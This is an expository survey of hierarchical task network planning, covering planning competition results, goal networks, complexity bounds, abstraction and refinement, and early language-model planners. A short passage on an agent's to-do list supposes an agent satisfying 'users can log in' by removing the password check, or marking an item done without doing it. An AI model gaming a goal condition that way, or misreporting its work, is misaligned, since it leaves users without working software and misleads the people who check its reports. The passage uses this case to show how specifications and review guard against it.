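The International Planning Competition began in 1998, and SHOP took part in an early track for planners with hand-tailored knowledge. The organisers dropped that track after 2000, and hierarchical planning did not return until 2020. Behnke, Höller and Bercher (2021), in *Proceedings of 10th International Planning Competition*, explain that in the new track the organisers instead gave every planner the same methods and tested how well it could use them. They had to settle on a language, write a program to verify plans and assemble benchmarks, since none existed.

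HyperTensioN won the 2020 track for totally ordered problems. It uses SHOP's loop, with no heuristic, and relies on rewriting the methods before the search starts. One rewrite, Pullup, moves a condition up the hierarchy if no earlier step could make it true. In the airfield example, Pullup alone can't move the requirement for a plane up to the method for `transportPackage`. It checks earlier steps only by predicate name, and driving a truck changes an `at` fact, so driving counts as a step that might change `at(plane, airfield)`. A second rewrite, Typredicate, fixes this by giving trucks, planes and packages separate versions of `at`. The third, Dejavu, detects when the planner is about to refine the same task again in a recursive loop.

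The win was "by a small margin", according to Magnaguagno, Meneguzzi and de Silva (2026), in *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition Optimizations*. It was also not a contest with the strongest heuristic planner. The organisers were developers of PANDA, which did not compete. Behnke, Pollitt and colleagues later ran both planners on the 2020 problems, with half an hour for each problem:

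| Domain | Problems | HyperTensioN | PANDA with relaxed composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| Minecraft-Regular | 59 | 58 | 43 |
| AssemblyHierarchical | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Multiarm-Blocksworld | 74 | 8 | 72 |
| All 24 domains | 892 | 572 | 710 |

PANDA and HyperTensioN both scored 15.0 on the competition's measure, which rewards speed. PANDA solved 138 more problems, but HyperTensioN was fast on the ones it solved. In tests by its developers, HyperTensioN solved 555 of the same problems with a one-minute limit. The machines and versions differed, but the competition's limit, which was thirty times as long, seems to have added few solutions. A blind search tends either to find a plan early or to spend its time on unproductive branches.

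By 2023, the competition had separate total-order tracks for finding plans quickly, finding good plans and finding provably optimal plans. PANDADealer won all three, and the runners-up were other versions of PANDA. Olz and colleagues call its lead over those versions in the speed track marginal, so the heuristic search they all share probably explains most of their success.

In *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024) present the result as progress for planners that ground the problem, which means replacing all variables with specific objects before the search. The leading planners of 2020 were lifted, meaning they filled in variables during the search, as SHOP does. But neither HyperTensioN nor the 2020 runner-up, Lilotane, entered in 2023, so the two results don't directly compare the two approaches. No single approach was best in every domain.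 A hypothetical planner that picked the best entrant for each total-order domain would have solved 590 problems, 45 more than PANDADealer.

A system that avoids partial order where possible won two of the three tracks for partially ordered problems. In *Grounded (Lifted) Linearizer at the IPC 2023*, Wu, Olz and colleagues describe its preprocessor, which turns the problem into a totally ordered one and passes it to an existing planner. If the ordered version has no solution, the system returns to the original problem. The benchmarks may have favoured this approach, because in most of the partially ordered domains available in 2020, only the top-level tasks were unordered and every other method was a fixed sequence.

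The International Planning Competition took place again in 2026, apparently without an HTN track. It held numeric tracks, and *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) announced a new track for epistemic planning, which deals with what agents know. HTN researchers still use the problems from the 2023 competition. For example, *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* uses them to test ways of removing unnecessary ordering constraints from finished plans.

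### The cost of writing methods

HyperTensioN's developers also tested each of its rewrites separately, which gives some idea of how much a blind planner depends on how people write its methods. With the original methods, it solved 370 of the 892 problems within a minute. With all three rewrites, the same search solved 555. In the Transport domain, whose methods have no conditions, the number solved rose from 0 to all 40. In the Rover domain, it solved all 30 problems either way, and the rewrites only added overhead because the designer had already used conditions well and handled any loops by hand.

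Rewrites and heuristics therefore save the writer much of the tuning, but they don't supply missing methods. If the library has no method for fetching truck 2 from the depot, the planner reports failure, just as it would if the delivery were impossible.

This makes the library the main practical obstacle. The writer has to anticipate cases such as the truck being elsewhere, the package already being on a truck, or the package starting at the airport. The cases also interact. A method for fetching a truck may call `get-to` and therefore loop unless the planner or the writer guards against it. *From Classical to Hierarchical* (2021), which converts classical benchmark domains into hierarchical ones, reports that methods were easy to write for some domains, but that relevant methods were difficult even to identify for others. It calls for more conversions to find out which kinds of domain suit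 a hierarchical description.

Other parts of the work are becoming easier. Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) found that heuristics written by language models solved nearly as many problems as the best available HTN planner on six standard domains. Techniques for repairing faulty domain models are less developed. Lutalo and Bercher found only one earlier technique for repairing totally ordered models that lack some of the necessary actions. Both that technique and their own need an example of a plan that the repaired model should allow, so someone who already knows how to do the task must provide one.

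## Tasks, goals and what each kind of tree can express

In an HTN planner, `transportPackage` is only a name, so the planner cannot detect that the task is unnecessary when the package is already at the office. A tree of goals avoids this problem because each node is a condition that a program can check against the state, but some activities are hard to describe as conditions.

### Building a house and having one

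Erol and colleagues describe building a house as a compound task that includes laying the foundation and putting up the walls. Having a house is a goal. Buying a house achieves the goal but does not accomplish the task, because the task requires the agent to build the house. They also give the example of a round trip to New York. The traveller ends up back at the starting point, so a condition on the final state cannot distinguish the trip from staying at home.

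Their 1994 language allowed both kinds of node. A goal task, `achieve[l]`, requires the fact *l* to be true at the end, and the empty plan is enough if *l* already holds. Otherwise, the planner can reach *l* only through the methods written for it.

### Hierarchical goal networks

Shivashankar, Kuter and Nau (2011), in *Hierarchical Goal Network Planning*, proposed a hierarchy made entirely of goals because HTN tasks do not correspond to classical goals, and this mismatch had repeatedly caused problems in applications. A common mistake is to translate a goal with two parts into two consecutive tasks. With the three blocks of the Sussman anomaly, the planner would put A on B, take A off again to put B on C, and report success although A is no longer on B. In the 2000 planning competition, the organisers disqualified SHOP because a faulty translation into HTN form had made it return an incorrect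 answer.

In the full definition, which Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012) gave in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, a method has preconditions and a sequence of subgoals *g*₁, …, *g*ₖ. The last subgoal, *g*ₖ, is what the method achieves. An action or method is relevant to a goal *g* if it makes at least part of *g* true and no part of it false. A plan for *g* from a state *s* takes one of three forms:

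- the empty plan, if *g* holds in *s*;
- an executable action relevant to *g*, followed by a plan for *g* from the new state;
- plans for the subgoals of a relevant method, in order, followed by a plan for *g* from the state they lead to.

The goal *g* stays on the planner's list until all its parts hold at the same time, which prevents the mistake with the blocks. So every plan for a goal network is also a correct plan for the corresponding classical problem.

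For the delivery, the method for moving a package between cities has three subgoals: the package is at airport 1, then at airport 2, then at the office. If the package starts at airport 1, the first subgoal already holds and the planner moves on to the second. The method for moving a package within a city starts with the subgoal that the truck is beside the package, so a truck at the depot needs only one more drive. An HTN library would need extra methods for these cases.

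Shivashankar and colleagues compared their planner, GDP, with SHOP2, the successor to SHOP, in five domains. GDP's domain descriptions contained 1,120 Lisp symbols and SHOP2's contained 2,138. Most of the difference came from Depots, where GDP's description had 360 symbols and SHOP2's had 1,279. In the other four domains together, the totals were 760 and 859. The goal version of the Towers of Hanoi was nearly twice as long as the task version because it needed two artificial actions to control when a ring could move. When the researchers shuffled the order of the methods, SHOP2 solved none of the problems, while GDP performed as before. However, no two of GDP's methods applied in the same situation, and the researchers expect shuffling to hurt GDP's performance too where several methods apply.

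Goal networks of this kind have the same expressive power as totally ordered HTN planning. The translation turns a task into a goal by adding to the state a fact that records the task's completion. A goal tree can therefore include a round trip to New York, but the condition it checks is a recorded fact that the traveller has made the trip.

### Networks with both kinds of node

A goal-task network, which Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues (2016) defined in *Hierarchical Planning*, uses the triple of labels, order and labelling from HTN planning, but a label can stand for either a task or a goal. The two kinds of node follow different rules:

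| Event | Task | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| The planner applies a method | The method's network replaces the task | The method's network goes before the goal, which stays |
| The planner applies an action | The task disappears | The state changes and the goal stays |
| The goal holds in the current state | Not applicable | The planner may remove the goal |

A program can translate any such network into an ordinary HTN problem. It replaces each goal *g* with a new task that has several methods. One method has no subtasks and applies only when *g* holds. Each of the others carries out a relevant action, or the contents of a relevant goal method, and then calls the new task again, so the task repeats until *g* is true.

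Goals and tasks also differ when two parts of a plan need the same thing. Suppose two packages at the house must go to airport 1 and there is only one truck. Each `truckTransport` contains its own drive to the airport, and standard HTN planning requires both drives. But the first drive leaves the truck at the airport, and no method brings it back to the house. Task sharing, a feature of the planning language ANML, lets the planner merge the two drives, so it can load both packages and drive once. With goals, the planner doesn't need to merge anything, because one drive makes "truck at the airport" true for both packages.

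Both kinds of network are still in use. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), for example, uses an HTN planner to formulate goals and expand them into plans, and discusses goal networks as a closely related representation.

### Advice or constraint

A hierarchy can have two purposes, and the home cinema example in the 2019 survey by Bercher, Alford and Höller helps to distinguish them. Suppose someone has to connect a disc player, an amplifier and a television so that the picture reaches the television and the sound reaches the amplifier. With a box of assorted cables, there are many combinations to try. A method that connects the player to the amplifier and then the amplifier to the television avoids most of this search. The hierarchy is only advice here, because the owner has no reason to reject another arrangement that works.

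Suppose a home cinema installer must switch everything off before plugging in a cable, and must test each connection before making the next. The finished system may look the same whether or not the installer did this, so a goal that describes only the final state can't enforce these rules. Here the hierarchy acts as a constraint because its methods define which plans are valid, and a shorter plan that skips the tests is wrong.

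Erol and colleagues give an example in which the writer of the methods wants to exclude a plan that would achieve the goal. An agent without a driving licence wants to be in New York. It could learn to drive, get a licence and go by car, but the writer may consider this unacceptable. The method for driving can therefore require that the agent already has a licence. In HTN planning, this requirement excludes the plan, provided that no other method includes getting a licence.

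The methods may look the same in either role, so whoever supplies them must also state which role they have. Otherwise, when a planner finds no plan within the hierarchy, nothing specifies whether it may search elsewhere.

### What happens when a planner may insert actions

Task insertion is one remedy for an incomplete library. It lets the planner add any executable action anywhere in the plan, whether or not a method contains it. If truck 2 is at the depot, the planner can add the missing drive. Insertion can also help repair a plan after an action fails.

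But insertion makes the hierarchy a weaker constraint. The planner can now add driving lessons for the agent without a licence. The home cinema plan must still include switching the amplifier off, but the planner could switch it on again just before plugging in a cable, unless the plug-in action requires the power to be off. Geier and Bercher (2011), in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, describe this as a change in the meaning of the hierarchy, from specifying what must not be in a plan in ordinary HTN planning to specifying what must be in it.

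If a network contains only goals and insertion is allowed, the methods may speed up the search but don't affect whether a plan exists. Alford, Shivashankar and colleagues point out that a planner can choose an order for the initial subgoals and solve a classical planning problem for each one in turn.

### Why a planner cannot always recognise failure

Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every HTN problem, whether a plan exists. Their proof uses context-free grammars, which have rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of symbols and letters. A grammar generates every word that its rules can produce. Methods work the same way, with compound tasks as the symbols and actions as the letters. The proof relies on a standard result in computer science, that no program can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether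 they have a word in common.

Geier and Bercher illustrate the proof with two small grammars, shown here with the same letters in both:

```
G → a Q b                    H → a R H  or  a b
Q → a Q  or  b Q  or  a  or  b      R → a  or  b
```

Both generate the word *abab*. To turn the question about common words into a planning problem, the proof gives each letter two actions, one for each grammar. G's actions write letters and H's actions read them. A fact called `turn` controls who goes next:

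| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| G writes *a* | `turn` | Add `written-a`, delete `turn` |
| H reads *a* | `written-a`, not `turn` | Delete `written-a`, add `turn` |
| G writes *b* | `turn` | Add `written-b`, delete `turn` |
| H reads *b* | `written-b`, not `turn` | Delete `written-b`, add `turn` |

The initial state contains only `turn`. The initial network contains the tasks G and H, with no order between them, and a last task that requires `turn`. Once G has written a letter, the only executable action is for H to read the same letter. For *abab*, the plan is to write *a*, read *a*, write *b*, read *b*, then repeat these four steps. Both tasks can finish only if they have produced the same word, so a plan exists exactly when the grammars share one. A program that could decide plan existence for every HTN problem could also decide whether any two grammars share a word,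 which no program can do.

A complete planner is still possible. It can work through ever larger decompositions and will eventually find a plan if one exists. If none exists, it may run forever, and a long search without success doesn't prove that there is no plan.

The example has only three reachable states. In classical planning, a shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a program can stop after a limited search. Here the plan returns to the state `turn` after every pair of actions, but the set of remaining tasks changes and can grow without limit.

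Erol and colleagues also used grammars to answer the complaint that compound tasks only make planning more efficient. For example, a task might have two methods, one that does nothing and one that loads a crate, performs the same task again, and unloads a crate. If the actions have no preconditions, the possible plans are exactly those with some number of loads followed by the same number of unloads. A classical problem has finitely many states, which cannot record an arbitrarily large number of loads, so no classical problem has exactly this set of plans. HTN planning is therefore strictly more expressive than classical planning, but this matters only when plans must follow the hierarchy, not when any plan that reaches the goal is acceptable.

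### What each restriction removes

Erol and colleagues found several restrictions that make HTN planning decidable. Alford, Bercher and Aha determined the exact computational complexity of most of the remaining cases in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning* (2015), and did the same for planning with task insertion in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (2015).

Four complexity classes are enough for problems without variables. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. EXPTIME allows exponential time, and NEXPTIME allows the same time for a program that may guess a solution and check it. EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. Each class contains the one before it. The table gives the class for deciding whether a plan exists, and in each decidable case the problem is among the hardest in its class.

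| Recursion in the methods | Total order | Partial order |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |
| At most one compound task per network, always last (regular) | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Only through the last task of a method (tail recursion) | PSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Unrestricted | EXPTIME | Undecidable |
| Unrestricted, with task insertion | PSPACE | NEXPTIME |

**Total order** removes interleaving. In the grammar problem, G would have to write its whole word before H could read the first letter, and `turn` prevents that. A planner can now treat each task as a step from one state to another and fill in a table showing, for every task and every pair of states, whether the task can lead from the first to the second. The table is exponentially large but finite.

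**A ban on recursion** limits the length of the plan, but the limit can still be high. If each task consists of two copies of the task one level below, ten methods produce 1,024 actions. Erol and colleagues mention manufacturing as a natural case, since no component of a product contains the whole product.

**Tail recursion** allows a task to repeat any number of times but limits how many tasks are waiting at once. The `get-to` method from the previous section, which first gets to an intermediate place and then drives on, is not tail-recursive because each use adds another drive to the waiting list. It would be tail-recursive if the truck first drove to a neighbouring place and then got to the destination from there. With *k* initial tasks, at most *r* subtasks per method and *h* levels in the hierarchy, the waiting list never exceeds *k* + *r*·*h* tasks under total order. Under partial order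 the bound is *k*·*r*ʰ, because the planner may have to expand many tasks before it finishes any of them.

**Regular** problems never have more than one compound task in the network, and that task must come last. They are exactly as hard as classical planning. Any classical problem can be written in this form, with a single compound task that either performs some action and then repeats itself, or stops. If the compound task can instead appear anywhere in the order, the problem is still decidable, but it is Ackermann-complete, which means that the time needed can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Zhang and Bercher (2025) report this 2024 result by Dekker and Behnke in *Computational Complexity of Planning for Recursive Primitive Task Networks*.

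**Task insertion** makes recursion unnecessary. If a task's decomposition contains the same task again further down, the planner can cut out everything between the two occurrences and insert any actions the plan still needs. In the grammar problem, it could supply letters missing from either word, so the two tasks would no longer have to generate the same word themselves. Geier and Bercher show that a solvable problem with *c* compound tasks, *v* facts and at most *b* subtasks in a method always has a solution with at most *b*ᶜ(2ᵛ + 1) tasks. A program can in principle check every plan up to that size.

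Finding an executable order for a partially ordered set of actions is NP-complete even without compound tasks, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) notes that the problem remains hard when the network has no ordering constraints. If the order is fixed and there are no variables, the planner only has to check each action once, in sequence.

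Variables usually raise the difficulty by one exponential, because one short method can stand for very many specific ones. The increase is often smaller if the methods name no particular objects, as with the truck method in HDDL.

These bounds are for the worst case, and the planners in the previous section solve many problems from the harder classes. The bounds still limit what a translation can achieve. Alford, Bercher and Aha show that translating partially ordered, tail-recursive problems into classical planning must make some of them exponentially larger.

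### An item on an agent's to-do list

It is often unclear whether an item on a to-do list is a task or a goal. *BAR* (2025) describes a language-model agent for Minecraft that divides each goal into one step and the subgoals that step requires. To obtain a diamond pickaxe, the step is to craft it, and one subgoal is to collect three diamonds. If the agent already has one diamond, "collect three diamonds" could mean finding three more (as a task) or two more (as a goal).

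"Fix the login bug" is ambiguous in a similar way. As an activity, it might consist of reproducing the fault, finding the cause, changing the code and running the tests. The item is finished once the agent has taken these steps, which it can confirm from its own log, even if users still can't log in. If a colleague fixed the bug overnight, the agent fails at the first step because there is no fault to reproduce. The HTN planner had the same problem when the package was already at the office.

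The item might be written as the condition "a user with the correct password can log in". It is finished once the condition is true, no matter who made it true, and the agent needs a way to test it. If the condition stays false, the agent has to keep working, and without a limit on time or cost it may never stop. Removing the password check would also satisfy the condition. To prevent this, the writer could add that the system must reject wrong passwords, or could use methods as a constraint and require a reviewer to approve every change to the login code.

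A condition can also become false again. If the next item on the list is a library upgrade that breaks the login page, the earlier tick only shows that login worked before the upgrade. The condition therefore has to be part of the overall goal as well, so that the agent tests it again at the end.

A tick works like the artificial facts that turn tasks into goals. A program can check the condition "Login item marked as done", but the agent can make it true just by marking the item. A goal-task network could instead list the investigation and the reviewed code change as tasks, followed by the goal that login works. The agent would have to complete both tasks and pass the login test before the item was finished.

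## When subproblems can be solved separately

A hierarchy that serves only as advice is useful because it reduces search. Suppose a plan needs 12 steps, with 3 choices at each step. A program that tries every sequence may have to examine 3¹² = 531,441 of them. If the plan divides into three parts of 4 steps and the program can search each part separately, it examines at most 3 × 3⁴ = 243 four-step sequences.

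The program also has to find the three parts. If it does this by choosing from 3 options at each of 3 abstract steps, it searches another 27 sequences, for a total of 270. The advantage grows with plan length, because another part of 4 steps adds 81 sequences to the separate searches but multiplies the undivided search by 81. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives a set of assumptions under which a hierarchy reduces search from exponential to linear in solution length.

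The argument rests on four premises:

- The program knows the state in which each part has to end.
- Each part is much easier than the whole problem.
- Work on one part does not undo or obstruct another.
- The program can complete its abstract plan in detail, so it never has to go back and look for a different one.

### Knowing where one part ends

Suppose the program divides the plan into three parts but has no target state for the end of step 4. The 81 sequences for the first part may lead to 81 different states, and the second search has to start from each of them. By the end of the third part, the program has examined 81 × 81 × 81 sequences, which is 531,441 again.

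Herbert Simon illustrated the point in 1962 with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar has to try half of the 100¹⁰ combinations on average, because he can't tell when a single dial is right. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve them one at a time, and the average falls to 50 settings per dial, or 500 in all.

Dividing the problem also helps little if one part contains most of the difficulty. With parts of 10, 1 and 1 steps, the total is 3¹⁰ + 3 + 3 = 59,055.

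In 1987, Richard Korf analysed a case of abstraction in which all the premises hold. In a simple version, a road map has *N* places, and √*N* of them are motorway junctions, spread evenly. A driver searches for a route to the nearest junction, then between junctions, then from the last junction to the destination. Each search covers about √*N* places, so on a map of a million places the driver considers about 3,000. With many levels of abstraction, each much sparser than the one below, the search grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

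A driver planning a route by motorway has only two gaps to fill, getting to the motorway and getting from it to the destination, because the motorway already exists. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, contrast this kind of hierarchy with the ABSTRIPS kind, in which each step of the abstract plan leaves a gap, with no guarantee in advance that the planner can fill them.

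### Subgoals that stay achieved

Korf called a set of subgoals serializable if a program can achieve them one after another, in some order, without undoing an earlier one. Delivering two packages is usually serializable, because the truck can go back and deliver the second without moving the first.

Whether subgoals are serializable depends on how they are stated. In the Sussman anomaly, the quickest way to put B on C leaves A covered. If the planner first puts C on the table as an additional subgoal, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything.

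Some problems have no such easy fix. For Rubik's Cube, the natural subgoals are the correct positions of the individual pieces, but every solution method Korf knew of disturbs pieces already in place. Korf's remedy was the macro-operator, a stored sequence of moves that may disturb earlier subgoals but restores them by the end. With a suitable set of macro-operators, a program can again deal with one piece at a time. The program does most of the search beforehand to find the macro-operators, and can then reuse them for every scrambled cube.

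Some evidence suggests that single subgoals are often easy. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* defines width, a number that bounds how hard a planning problem is. Their search procedure keeps a new state only if it contains a fact, or a small combination of facts, that has not appeared earlier in the search. The procedure takes time exponential in the width, but many benchmark domains have a small width when the goal is a single fact, so it solves these problems in low polynomial time.

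The benchmarks themselves mostly have goals with several parts. For these, Lipovetzky and Geffner use the same search to achieve one more part at a time while keeping the earlier ones achieved. This works well if the planner can recover from achieving the parts in a bad order. But if the first of two deliveries uses the last of the fuel, the second becomes impossible.

### Parts that interact a little

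Few real problems divide into completely independent parts. Simon called the usual case near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior.

Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures differ at first, cubicles in the same room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms. Over a day the other rooms matter, but it is enough to know their average temperatures.

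Suppose the first two parts of the 12-step plan interact so strongly that the program has to solve them together. It then examines 3⁸ + 3⁴ = 6,642 sequences instead of 243. Bacchus and Yang give the general rule that if *r* gaps interact, each needing *k* actions with *b* choices per action, the search grows with *b*ʳᵏ. The largest group of interacting parts therefore accounts for most of the search.

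Now suppose the first part can end in either of two states, and only that end state affects the second part. One search of 81 sequences finds a way to reach each state, and the program solves the second part once from each. If the third part always starts from the same state, the total is 81 + 2 × 81 + 81 = 324. The parts still interact, but the program only has to pass on a short description of the result, so it keeps most of the saving. Similarly, in the delivery example, the flight depends on where the first truck leaves the package but not on the truck's route.

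### Abstract plans that cannot be completed

A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a concrete one. Bacchus and Yang introduced the property for ABSTRIPS-style hierarchies, which leave out preconditions at the higher levels. If the property holds, the planner never has to return to a higher level for another plan.

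The reverse relation is easier to guarantee. Yang, Tenenberg and Woods, in *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, prove for their planner ABTWEAK that a solution at the lowest level implies a structurally similar one at the highest. A planner can therefore give up if the simplified problem has no solution. But the real problem may be impossible even if the simplified one can be solved. Robot planners often run into this difficulty. A sequence such as "pick up the cup, put it on the shelf" may be correct at the level of tasks, although the arm has no collision-free path to the shelf.

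An abstract plan can also fail because its steps don't connect. Suppose city 1 has an airfield and an airport, and the abstract description treats both as "an airport in city 1". A truck can reach the airfield, and a plane can leave from the airport, but the road to the airport is closed. The abstract plan is to take the package to an airport in city 1 and fly it to city 2. Each step is possible separately, but the truck journey ends at the airfield and the flight starts at the airport. Language models also write decompositions whose steps are valid separately but don't connect.

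In 2012, Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, distinguished three degrees of refinement for a path through abstract states:

| Refinement | What must exist in the original problem |
|---|---|
| Trivial | A path between some pair of states that match the two ends |
| Weak | A path that also passes through a matching state for every abstract state in between |
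| Strong | A path from every matching state to every matching state for the next abstract state |

If every abstract path has a trivial refinement, the planner doesn't have to look for another abstract path, but the path's intermediate states may not help guide the search. With weak refinement, the planner can use those states as subgoals, though it may choose the wrong concrete state for one of them and have to choose again. With strong refinement, any choice works. The airport example doesn't have even trivial refinement.

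### The cost of failed refinements

Bacchus and Yang also worked out what happens when only some abstract plans are refinable. In their model, a planner starts at the most abstract level, *n*, and works down to level 0. Every gap takes *k* actions to fill, so each refinement makes the plan *k* times longer. A plan at level *i* has *k*ⁿ⁻ⁱ gaps, and filling one costs about *b*ᵏ, where *b* is the number of choices per action. If every refinement succeeds, the total is

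*b*ᵏ(1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹),

which is roughly proportional to the length of the finished plan when *b* and *k* stay fixed.

Each plan has *B* candidate refinements, and any given plan is refinable with probability *p*. If the planner reaches a dead end, it tries another candidate. Their formulas allow a worked example with *n* = 4, *k* = 3 and *B* = 10, so that the finished plan has 81 actions. The table shows the expected cost, assuming that a solution exists, as a multiple of the cost when every refinement succeeds:

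| Chance that a plan is refinable | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 99% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 8.1 |
| 70% | 18.3 |
| 50% | 23.2 |
| 30% | 21.5 |
| 10% | 11.0 |
| 1% | 5.8 |

As *p* increases, the amount of search rises steeply, then falls. When refinements rarely succeed, the planner examines many bad plans but abandons most of them after one level. In the middle range, a bad plan often survives for several levels before it fails, and by then the planner has filled in a lot of detail. Between *p* = 1/*B* and *p* = 1, the extra factor is of the order of (*pB*)ⁿ⁻¹, so adding levels can increase the search. Bacchus and Yang doubt that the region below 1/*B*, where there is little search, has much practical use, because most abstract plans have many candidate refinements, which makes the region tiny.

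Even the worst row of the table involves far less search than planning without a hierarchy. With three choices per action, it corresponds to about 25,000 units of search, while an undivided search for 81 actions has 3⁸¹ sequences, more than 10³⁸. Yet Bacchus and Yang report that in experiments with ABSTRIPS and ABTWEAK, abstraction sometimes slowed the planner down in hierarchies where many abstract plans could not be refined. The model assumes that gaps are short and independent, which real gaps may not be, and it omits the overhead of running a hierarchy. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* describes the middle range as a phase boundary where abstraction may bring no benefit.

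The analysis implies that, for a given set of success probabilities, a hierarchy usually does better if the risky refinements come first. ABSTRIPS followed this principle when it checked for a grinder before planning a trip to the bank. Bacchus and Yang's program HIGHPOINT measures how often refinements succeed in test problems and uses the results to improve hierarchies generated by Knoblock's ALPINE.

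### Good refinements of a bad plan

A planner can satisfy the downward refinement property and still do badly. Bäckström and Jonsson proved in 1995 that abstraction hierarchies can make planning exponentially slower and lead to plans exponentially longer than necessary. This can happen even with hierarchies from ALPINE, the program Knoblock had used to demonstrate exponential speed-ups.

A small example shows how a plan can become so long. An agent wants to enter a vault. It can open 20 simple locks, one action each, or it can use a door that opens in one action once a 20-digit binary counter shows all ones. The counter starts at zero, and each counter action adds 1. At an abstract level that ignores the counter, the locks take 20 actions and the door takes one, so the planner chooses the door. It must then add 1,048,575 counter actions to the plan. Every abstract plan in this example is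 refinable, so the planner never backtracks to try the locks.

Bäckström and Jonsson, in *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, trace the problem to the definition of refinement, which doesn't include plan length or cost. Even when an abstract plan is guaranteed to have a concrete version, a shorter concrete plan that doesn't refine that abstract plan can still exist.

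By the time of that paper, in 2013, most planners that used abstraction had switched to searching the original problem directly, using the length of the abstract solution only to estimate the remaining distance. If the estimate never exceeds the true distance, algorithms such as A* still find a shortest plan. For the vault, the estimate for the door is 1, which is far too low, but the planner detects this as the counter actions accumulate and turns to the locks. However, this approach loses the saving that came from dividing the problem into separate searches.

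### Angelic semantics

Another approach keeps the abstract plan but checks whether it can be refined before committing to it. Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed this in 2007 and called it angelic semantics. They describe a compound task by its reachable set, which contains every state that some refinement of the task can lead to from a given state.

Consider the delivery again, with a plane at airport 1 and none at the airfield. The abstract plan has three tasks: take the package to an airport in the first city, fly it to airport 2, and take it to the office by truck. The planner works out the reachable states one task at a time:

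| After this task | Where the package can be |
|---|---|
| Take it to an airport | The airfield or airport 1 |
| Fly it to airport 2 | Airport 2, but only from airport 1 |
| Take it to the office | The office |

The last set contains a state that satisfies the goal, so at least one refinement of the plan works. The planner can commit to the plan before planning any truck actions. SHOP's loop, in contrast, planned the whole journey to the airfield before it found that there was no plane.

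The planner then works backwards to choose the states in between. The package must be at airport 2 before the last task and at airport 1 before the flight. This leaves three separate problems, each with a known start and end and a guaranteed solution. So the planner has established the first and last premises of the original argument instead of assuming them.

The semantics is "angelic" because the planner chooses among the refinements. If an opponent chose, the same plan would not be guaranteed to work, since the opponent could send the package to the airfield.

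Exact reachable sets can be very expensive to compute, because asking whether a compound task can lead to a particular state is itself an HTN planning problem. Marthi, Russell and Wolfe therefore use two approximations. A lower description includes only states that the task can certainly reach, and an upper description includes every state that it might reach. The planner applies both to the whole plan:

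- If the lower set contains a goal state, the planner commits to the plan.
- If the upper set contains no goal state, the planner discards it.
- Otherwise, the planner refines one of the tasks and checks again.

Suppose the lower description of `truckTransport` covers only cases with a truck beside the package, while the upper one allows any truck in the city. With truck 2 at the depot, the office is in the upper set but not the lower one, so the planner has to check whether any method fetches a truck. If the second city has no trucks, the planner can discard the plan without checking the methods.

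A 2008 paper by the same three researchers added optimistic and pessimistic bounds on the cost of reaching each state to the descriptions. Their planner can then search for the lowest-cost plan, which addresses the weakness in the vault example. Accurate bounds would show that the door requires about a million actions before the planner commits to it. But the guarantees depend on correct descriptions. If a lower description includes a state that the task can't reach, the planner may commit to an impossible plan.

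*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) seeks a similar guarantee for an entire abstract model. The framework relates an abstract model of an agent to a detailed one by mapping each abstract action to a program in the detailed model and each abstract fact to a formula. The abstraction is sound if the two models satisfy a form of bisimulation, meaning roughly that corresponding states agree on the facts and allow corresponding steps. The agent can then plan in the abstract model and carry out the refined plan in the detailed one.

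Angelic planning as described here also requires the tasks to be in a total order. The planner uses the states that one task can end in as the starting states of the next, which is correct only if the first task finishes before the second begins. This fails in the grammar problem from the previous section, where tasks G and H can finish only by taking turns. The reachable set of each task on its own is empty, so a planner that relied on these sets would discard both orders, even when the two tasks can be completed together. To avoid this mistake, the description of G would have to include the intermediate states where H can take its turn, which would bring back much of the detail that the abstract plan left out.

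## Language models as authors of the decomposition

Every planner described so far needs a formal description of the available actions, and an HTN planner also needs a method library. A language model can suggest subtasks from little more than a task's name. For "put a clean mug on the desk", it will probably propose finding a mug, washing it and taking it to the desk, even if nobody has written a method for that task.

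### From prompts to planners

In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google used this ability to answer questions. In their technique, least-to-most prompting, the model first lists simpler questions that lead up to the original one. It then answers them in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier answers.

In the same year, Wenlong Huang and colleagues applied the idea to actions by having language models write out household chores step by step, without training them for it. Many steps looked sensible but matched no action in the simulated household, so a second model replaced each step with the most similar permitted one. SayCan, a Google robot system also from 2022, limited the model to a fixed list of skills. It ranked them by combining the language model's estimate of each skill's usefulness with a learned estimate of whether the robot could carry it out from its current position.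 *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) describes SayCan's language model as issuing commands such as "put the Coke on the counter", while a lower-level agent handles motor actions such as closing the gripper.

ReAct, another technique from 2022, has no separate plan. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Researchers still use it as the standard baseline for agents. On long tasks, the model has to keep track of an unwritten plan while its history fills up with old observations.

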